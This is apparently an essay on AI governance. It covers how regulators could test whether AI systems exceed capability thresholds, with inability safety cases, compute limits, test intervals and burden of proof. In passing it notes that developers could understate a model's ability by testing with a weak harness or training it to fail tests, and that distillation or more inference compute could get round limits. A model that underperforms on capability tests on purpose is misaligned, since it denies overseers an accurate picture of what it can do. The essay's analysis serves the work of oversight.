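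Other AI models aren't yet a dependable substitute for the examiners. When the same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, it described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". Sol may have been right, but if the new model is better at mathematics, a regulator has no particular reason to believe Sol's assessment over the proof.

The release also doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Dividing 372 groups by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but this isn't a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, and some of them may be wrong. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve. A regulator would need those too, along with the model's unsuccessful attempts at problems it did solve.

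### Checking proofs by computer

Mathematics has an advantage over other fields because a computer can check any proof formalised in a programming language such as Lean. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release had a Lean version.

A Lean proof is close to ideal evidence that a system has reached a threshold, because checking the proof doesn't require the ability needed to write it. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, which is usually far easier than following the proof but can require a specialist.

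The written paper may also contain a different argument from the one the computer checked. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and supplied both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared them in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). The two versions split an expression differently at one step, and OpenAI's paper then relied on a published result that the Lean proof didn't use.

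According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two separate proofs. A test of ability needs only one valid proof, so the mismatch between the paper and the code hardly matters there. It matters much more to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper, because they may be studying an argument that no computer has verified.

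The lack of a Lean proof, however, is weak evidence of inability. More than half of the main results in the October release had no Lean proof, yet Sutherland still expects most of the results to hold up. In late October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof of a result about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It withheld the text while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. A regulator couldn't properly count the proof as a success or a failure until the committee or others had checked it.

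### Contests and consistency checks

Nobody needs to judge the quality of the work when the rules decide who wins, as in chess or a hacking contest where one side attacks a network and the other defends it.

Contests also show how large a lead is. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

The best chess program of 2020 had a rating of 3,558, which is 676 points above the highest human rating ever. If human and computer ratings are comparable, a human with that record rating would score about two points in 100 games against the program, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half.

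A loss is harder to interpret, as KataGo's defeat by an amateur shows. Most professional work has no opponent and no clear endpoint, so contests can't replace other tests in medicine, law or engineering.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose a way to test a model when nobody knows the right answer. The tester asks it related questions and checks whether its answers are consistent. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, even though nobody can yet tell which.

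Researchers tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Some changes to a position don't affect who should win, so the program's rating should stay the same after them.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | Rating changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
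| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but could be extreme. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. Letting the program search eight times as many possibilities reduced failures by a factor of only about three to seven. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures by searching for them deliberately as by sampling at random.

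These checks can't show whether a system is above or below a human threshold. Leela gives contradictory answers but still plays chess far better than any person, and a useless program that rated every position as a draw would pass all four checks. The method does set an upper limit on accuracy, which is unusual for a test without an answer key. If 10% of non-overlapping pairs of answers are contradictory, at least 5% of all the answers are wrong. To compare this with human performance, a regulator would have to give experts the same questions, since people contradict themselves too.

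| Method | Where it works | What a good result shows | What a bad result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking proofs by computer | Mathematics, and software with an exact specification | The system solved the problem as stated | Little, because a correct proof may have no formal version |
| Head-to-head contest | Games and other tasks with a clear winner | The system beats those opponents | The opponents are better or have found a weakness |
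| Consistency check | Related questions whose answers must fit together | Little, because consistent answers can all be wrong | At least one answer is wrong |

None of these methods would show whether a system gives better advice on pension reform than the best economists. For work like that, a regulator has to use panels of experts or wait for the results. This makes a threshold at top-human level much harder to enforce than one at expert level, where many qualified people can judge the work.

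### How an inability case works

A developer that wants an exemption can combine its test results into an inability case, which is a type of safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, worked out a detailed template for cyberattacks. In it, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, break the developer's main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test:

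1. **Overall claim:** The system creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer divides this into attacks of a known kind and new kinds of attack.
2. **Scenarios:** For known attacks, the developer describes who might attack, how and what. In one scenario, the system helps a technically minded non-expert attack a power grid as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could.
3. **Test tasks:** The developer chooses exercises that require the same skills and sets pass marks, based on how well people at each level perform.
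4. **Set-up:** Testers decide whether people will use the system to do the exercises or an agent will do them alone.
5. **Result:** The system scores below the pass mark, and the developer shows that the testers made a thorough effort to draw out its abilities.

Each step depends on a further assumption, for instance that the list of scenarios is complete or that the exercises resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues want developers to state what could make the argument fail. It could fail if a developer picks tasks on which its system performs badly, or if a government uses a secret collection of software flaws to train the system better than the testers could.

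An inability case holds only if all of these assumptions are true. If it depends on five independent assumptions and the developer is 90% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is about 59%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the developer would have to be about 99% sure of each assumption.

The template has no test for new kinds of attack, since nobody can write an exercise for an attack nobody has imagined. Instead, it requires the developer to watch for such attacks after release, revise the case and withdraw the system if necessary. These are reasonable precautions, but they don't show that the system is incapable of such attacks. The developer also can't withdraw the system if it has published the weights, because it can't take back the copies.

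That gap matters most near the top of the human range. Testers can list what a system below expert level will do, since it will mostly do things people already know how to do, but a system that exceeds experts may find methods that testers haven't listed.

The ban's aggregation rule affects how much a developer has to prove. If the ban covers systems at expert level in at least eight of ten domains, the developer needs to show inability in only three, and it can choose the three where its system is weakest. If the ban applies when a system reaches the threshold in any of five dangerous domains, the developer needs to show inability in all five. If it is 95% confident about each domain and the errors are independent, it can be only about 77% confident that the system is below the threshold in all five.

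### How far below is far enough

Barnett and Thiergart's scepticism goes a little too far if it is taken to rule out every inability case. AlphaFold's design is enough to show, without any tests, that no prompt will make it draft a contract, because it produces protein structures. A general model is also very unlikely to have hidden expert ability if it fails at nearly everything a beginner can do, even after skilled testers have tried hard to help it.

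The cases in between depend on how much a system could still gain from better elicitation. Odds measure this better than percentage points, because scores are compressed near 0% and 100%. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-4 Turbo's odds rose about 47-fold when its score went from 5% to 71%, and Astra's rose about 42-fold when its score went from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum effort.

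Suppose experts score 70% on a test. The table shows how low a system's score must be to stay below theirs after a further gain.

| Allowance for later gains in the odds | Highest score that keeps the system below 70% |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 54% |
| 5-fold | 32% |
| 10-fold | 19% |
| 45-fold | 5% |

If the testers used only a basic set-up, a 45-fold allowance is prudent, because gains of that size have happened. The system would then have to score under 5%, and 60 attempts with no successes would be barely enough to show that. If the testers used fine-tuning, suitable tools and the best harness available, they have probably already captured most of the easy gains, so a tenfold allowance seems defensible. However, two striking examples are weak evidence for any exact number.

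By that standard, no one could make a convincing case that the leading general models are unable to do freelance work at expert level. On the Remote Labor Index, where expert level is at least 50%, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. A fourfold rise in its odds of success would take it past 50%, and allowing for a tenfold rise would require a score below about 9%. GPT-5.2's score of 2.5% would have qualified, but early agents were restricted, so a strict regulator would have asked for a better test first.

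An inability case also needs updating. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes how safety-critical industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they take a system out of service. For an AI model, the developer would have to repeat the tests whenever someone published a better harness or a new way to give the model memory. A system that scored 15% against the experts' 70% might still be exempt after one such improvement but not after a second.

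## Compute limits, safety margins and the burden of proof

A regulator often has to decide whether to permit a system before any test can settle how capable it is, sometimes because the developer hasn't trained it yet. A compute threshold limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. A regulator can apply one without testing the system, because a developer can estimate the number in advance and an inspector can check it.

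### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) based their November 2025 draft international agreement on compute limits. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers could build it safely.

The draft by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as AI with "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, and the draft doesn't require such a test. Instead, anyone who exceeds the computation limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

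| Computation used in training (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approved techniques only, with written permission from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Over 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles |
| Over 10^23, in further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

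Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They also don't know how much computation would produce a dangerous model. Because setting the limit too high could be catastrophic, they set it slightly below the computation used to train good models as of August 2025. DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 operations, a hundred times the proposed limit. Sanders and Casar's bill would trigger a pause at ten times the limit, and Aguirre's cap is a thousand times the limit.

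Monitoring starts at 10^22 because models of that size have so far seemed harmless and hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach it. The separate limit on further training deals with the 50 to 100 models that already exceeded 10^24 in mid-2025. Many of their developers have published the weights, so no government could stop people from using these models, but inspectors could prevent large modifications.

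Scher and colleagues call all these numbers guesses. They point out that arms-control treaties often use numerical caps to avoid disputes over wording. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

### Counting chips

Computation is easier to verify than intelligence because it requires physical equipment. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. An inspector who knows the number of chips at a site, their speed and how long they have been running can calculate the maximum computation the site could have done. The developer can't lower this maximum by testing the model with a poor harness or training it to fail a test. For example, a site with 1,000 H100s working at half their maximum speed would need about 23 days to reach 10^24 operations.

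The hard part of enforcing a compute limit is finding the chips. Scher and colleagues would require countries to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility within 120 days. Governments would use sales records, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers to find undeclared clusters. Inspectors would also have to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one, which would probably require continuous physical access at first.

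### How a fixed limit loosens

A limit of 10^24 operations would permit more capable models each year, because researchers keep finding better algorithms and training data. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the limit that would hold ability constant after t years is:

10^24 ÷ g^t

Scher and colleagues take a g of 3 from a study of progress between 2012 and 2023. After four years, the limit would have to fall to 10^24 ÷ 81, or about 1.2 × 10^22. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could do that much training in about nine days at full speed.

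Other estimates of g vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives its author's own views, lists estimates from 1.1 to 300 and gives a best guess of 10. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post, calculates a g of 16 to 60 from recent models but predicts about 20 for the following year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports a much lower figure.

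| Source | g | Range given | Equivalent limit after one year | Time until the equivalent limit is 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 | Not given | 4.5 × 10^23 | 5.7 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 | Not given | 3.3 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 2.0 years |
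| MIRI post | 20 | 2 to 200 | 5.0 × 10^22 | 1.5 years |

The last column also shows how long it would take for a run at the 10^24 limit to match a run that used 10^26 operations when the limit took effect. If g is 10, a fixed limit would permit models as capable as those from today's largest training runs within about two years.

Chips are also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If g is 3, the cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor of 3.9 a year, so matching the result of a $10 million training run would cost about $43,000 four years later. As the cost fell, a regulator would have to watch more people.

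A strict limit might slow this decline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most past gains to a few changes that help large models much more than small ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes University of Chicago research which found that the biggest advances took a lot of computation to develop and confirm. If nobody could do large training runs, such advances might become rarer. But the estimate of 2.2 relies on experiments with at most about 10^18 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the scale it applies to, so a regulator shouldn't count on it.

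Scher and colleagues would address the problem by restricting the research itself. They acknowledge that this is normally a bad idea but argue that limiting computation alone would let AI keep improving through better algorithms. Some advances are also sudden. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which is equivalent to roughly two years of average progress.

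If research continued, the limit would have to keep falling. Under the draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. It would be safer for the limit to fall automatically each year unless both governments agreed to leave it unchanged.

### Distillation and computation in use

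A lower limit would still miss some ways to get more ability from less training. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% as much computation to train. If the same ratio held for today's models, a run of 10^24 operations could nearly reproduce a model that had taken 3.3 × 10^25. Developers could distil large models that existed before a ban, so a law should state whether the larger model's training counts towards the limit.

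A company can also improve a model's results by using more computation when it runs the model, which a limit on training alone does not restrict. Davidson and colleagues found that generating many solutions and picking the best can improve results as much as far more training would. Aguirre also caps how fast a system may run, but Scher and colleagues leave out such controls because these would be more invasive. This is one reason they want training to stop before it produces a model that would be dangerous to run.

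A compute threshold is therefore useful for deciding which developers must report, undergo inspection and submit to tests. It works less well as the sole definition of a banned system, and it becomes less suitable the longer the limit stays the same.

### How much AI can improve between tests

If a regulator does rely on tests, it must allow for progress between them. Suppose a law bans systems with a time horizon of 40 hours or more, horizons double every four months, and the regulator tests a developer's best model every six months. Between tests, the horizon can grow by a factor of:

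2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

The regulator should therefore permit only models with horizons below about 14 hours (40 ÷ 2.8). A successor to a model just above that level could exceed 40 hours before the next test.

The calculation assumes that progress continues at a steady pace, here close to METR's estimate of 3.6 months per doubling and the four to five months that Ho and colleagues found. It also assumes that the tests are accurate, that the regulator acts on the day it gets the result, and that the time horizon is a good measure of whatever makes the system dangerous. The growth rate describes successive models, so it applies to a developer that keeps training new ones. A finished model improves only when someone retrains it or finds a better way to use it.

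The table shows the highest horizon a regulator could permit under a 40-hour ban.

| Time between tests | If horizons double every four months | If they double every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 34 hours | 28 hours |
| 3 months | 24 hours | 14 hours |
| 6 months | 14 hours | 5 hours |
| 12 months | 5 hours | 38 minutes |

Delays count as time between tests. If a regulator takes three months to analyse the results and issue a decision, the interval grows from six months to nine, and the permitted level falls from 14 hours to about 8.

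Measurement error matters even more. The upper end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.2 times its central estimate. Allowing for both an error of that size and six months of growth would require a twelvefold margin and lower the permitted level to about 3.3 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, with a horizon of about 11.3 hours by METR's usual method, would be legal under the smaller margin but not the larger one. Multiplying the allowances is cautious because it assumes that growth and measurement error both turn out badly. If the regulator also allowed for better elicitation, it could end up banning almost everything.

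Progress might also speed up between tests. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress, and their method usually detected it within two to three months. If horizons began to double every two months and the regulator noticed after three, horizons would have grown by a factor of about 2.8. The original margin would barely be enough, and only if the regulator could test immediately and stop any model that failed.

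But the method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. With that many false positives, a reported acceleration is a good reason to test a model earlier, which costs relatively little, but a poor reason to ban it.

### When doubt should lead to a ban

A margin that covers every possible error would forbid far too much, so the regulator needs a rule for how much doubt to tolerate. Let p be the probability that a system is over the threshold, C1 the cost of banning a safe system, and C2 the cost of allowing a dangerous one. A ban does harm only if the system is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Permission does harm only if the system is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × C2. Banning is the better choice when:

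p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

Rearranging this gives:

p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If C2 is 99 times C1, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. A regulator that is 98% sure a system is below the threshold should then still ban it.

The rule treats every system over the threshold as dangerous. If only one in ten such systems would cause a catastrophe, C2 should be a tenth of the catastrophe's cost. The rule also limits the regulator to banning or permitting a system, although the regulator could often restrict it or order more tests.

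People disagree widely about the costs, and the cut-off moves with them.

| C2 as a multiple of C1 | Ban if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% |

A regulator that couldn't choose between 9 and 9,999 might give each estimate equal weight and use the average, 5,004. The cut-off would then be 0.02%, close to the one for the higher estimate alone, so anyone who could get an extreme estimate taken seriously would in effect set the policy. Testing can't support such a low cut-off either, since a success rate of almost 5% is still possible after 60 failures in a row. The rule is therefore more useful for identifying a disagreement than for resolving it.

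The rule helps clarify an argument by Scher and colleagues, who write that many experts put the chance that AI advances will cause human extinction at around 10%, and argue that this is unacceptable. Under the rule, a 10% risk justifies a ban if extinction would be more than nine times as bad as losing the benefits of a safe system. Almost anyone who accepts the 10% figure should agree that extinction would be that much worse. But the figure refers to future AI in general, and the chance that any particular model would cause extinction could be far lower.

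### Banning a system and punishing a person

Criminal courts face the opposite imbalance. The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the same formula gives a cut-off of 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. Courts don't put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", but the standard is far closer to 91% than to 1%.

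A legislature can use both standards if it separates the decision to permit a system from the decision to punish its developer. An agency could refuse permission for a system because of a 2% chance that it was over the threshold, but imprisoning an engineer on that evidence would be unjust. The crime should be training or releasing a system without permission, which a prosecutor can prove beyond reasonable doubt without showing how intelligent the system is. A compute limit makes proof even easier, because records of chip use can show whether someone exceeded it.

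The MIRI draft presumes that anyone who exceeds 10^24 operations is trying to build superintelligence, which would cause trouble if a country copied it into its criminal law. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court reversed a homicide conviction because jurors might have understood the judge to mean that they had to presume the defendant's intent. A prosecutor probably couldn't rely on the draft's presumption either. However, the draft binds governments, so each country could leave out the presumption and make exceeding the limit an offence in itself.

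### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

| Rule | Who must prove something | What they must prove | Result if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on systems over a threshold | The regulator or prosecutor | The system is over the threshold | The system stays legal |
| Licence | The developer | The system is below the threshold or safe enough | The system stays off the market |
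| Safe harbour from strict liability | The developer | The system meets the conditions for protection, such as being weak on one axis | The system stays legal, but its developer pays for any harm |

Suppose a system has a 30% chance of being over the threshold. A ban that required the regulator to show that the system was more likely than not over the threshold would leave it legal. A licensing agency that required 99% confidence that the system was under the threshold would refuse it. If C2 is 99 times C1, refusal is the right result, so licensing handles this case better even though a ban sounds stricter.

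Under licensing, few developers could honestly claim 99% confidence in an inability case, because such a case depends on many assumptions. An agency that required that confidence would approve only obviously weak systems, and pressure to approve more might lead it to drop the requirement.

A safe harbour from liability suits smaller dangers. Aguirre would use it to encourage companies to build limited, controllable systems, but liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a system caused a catastrophe, its developer would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no court to order payment.

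The MIRI draft bans large training runs and requires a licence for medium-sized ones. Either the American or the Chinese inspectors could refuse permission for a medium-sized run, and a developer could lose permission solely for denying them enough access to its data. This gives the developer a strong incentive to produce evidence, but it also allows one government to block a rival's harmless project.

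A similar question is who must justify ending a ban. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Hardin quotes in full, puts the burden on those who want to lift a ban. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for doing so, including a years-long record of success in AI safety research. If a ban instead expired after five years unless lawmakers renewed it, its supporters would have to make the case for it again.

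### The useful systems a ban would forbid

A low cut-off forbids many safe systems. If 1,000 systems each had a 2% chance of being over the threshold, a regulator using a 1% cut-off would ban all of them, although about 980 would be safe. If C2 is 99 times C1, the ban still does less harm than allowing them all, because it causes 980 × C1 of harm and prevents 20 × C2, or 1,980 × C1. But some people could go without a medicine they needed because one of the 980 safe systems that could have helped to discover it was banned.

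Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, made this kind of objection to Sanders and Casar's bill. In *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026), he argues that better AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He says these benefits are already tangible, while many of the worst risks remain speculative. He wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development. ITIF's *Don’t Put Artificial Barriers* (2019) similarly criticised policies that focus on hypothetical worst cases.

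Castro is right that C1 is real, and supporters of a ban sometimes write as though it were zero. But calling a risk speculative doesn't show that it is below 1%. He would have to argue either that the probability is very small or that the possible harm isn't much larger than the lost benefits, and he estimates neither in his statement.

His point about China is stronger. He argues that China will not stop because the United States does, so an American ban would give up the benefits without removing the danger. If a ban prevents only a fraction f of the harm, the cut-off becomes:

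C1 ÷ (C1 + f × C2)

The cut-off rises from 1% to about 9% when C2 is 99 times C1 and f is one-tenth. It would rise further if falling behind China also made the ban more harmful. Scher and colleagues largely agree with the objection when only one country imposes a ban. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which is why they want a global agreement. The objection is therefore strong against Sanders and Casar's bill if the United States acts alone, but much weaker against an agreement that includes China.

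Supporters of a ban can also reduce C1. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would sacrifice useful abilities, but people could keep using existing models, and safe applications could get exemptions. Aguirre argues that tools under human control could provide most of what people want from AI, including medical and scientific advances. His three-part test would allow a brilliant but narrow medical system. If a ban blocked a safe system, the developer could bring it back once better tests existed, so the ban would usually only delay its benefits. That delay could still do great harm, since many people would die if an effective cancer drug arrived a year late.

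Another way to lower C1 is to act before a ban is needed. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favour measures that governments would have little reason to regret even if the risk proves small, such as giving the government more information about automated AI research and developing ways to verify international agreements. They also want governments to specify in advance when such research would become severely dangerous. They aren't certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm.

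A regulator could also raise the permitted level by testing more often. With horizons doubling every four months, testing monthly instead of every six months could raise the level under a 40-hour ban from 14 hours to 34. The extra tests would be expensive, but they would allow systems between those two levels, which are among the most useful that a ban would otherwise forbid.
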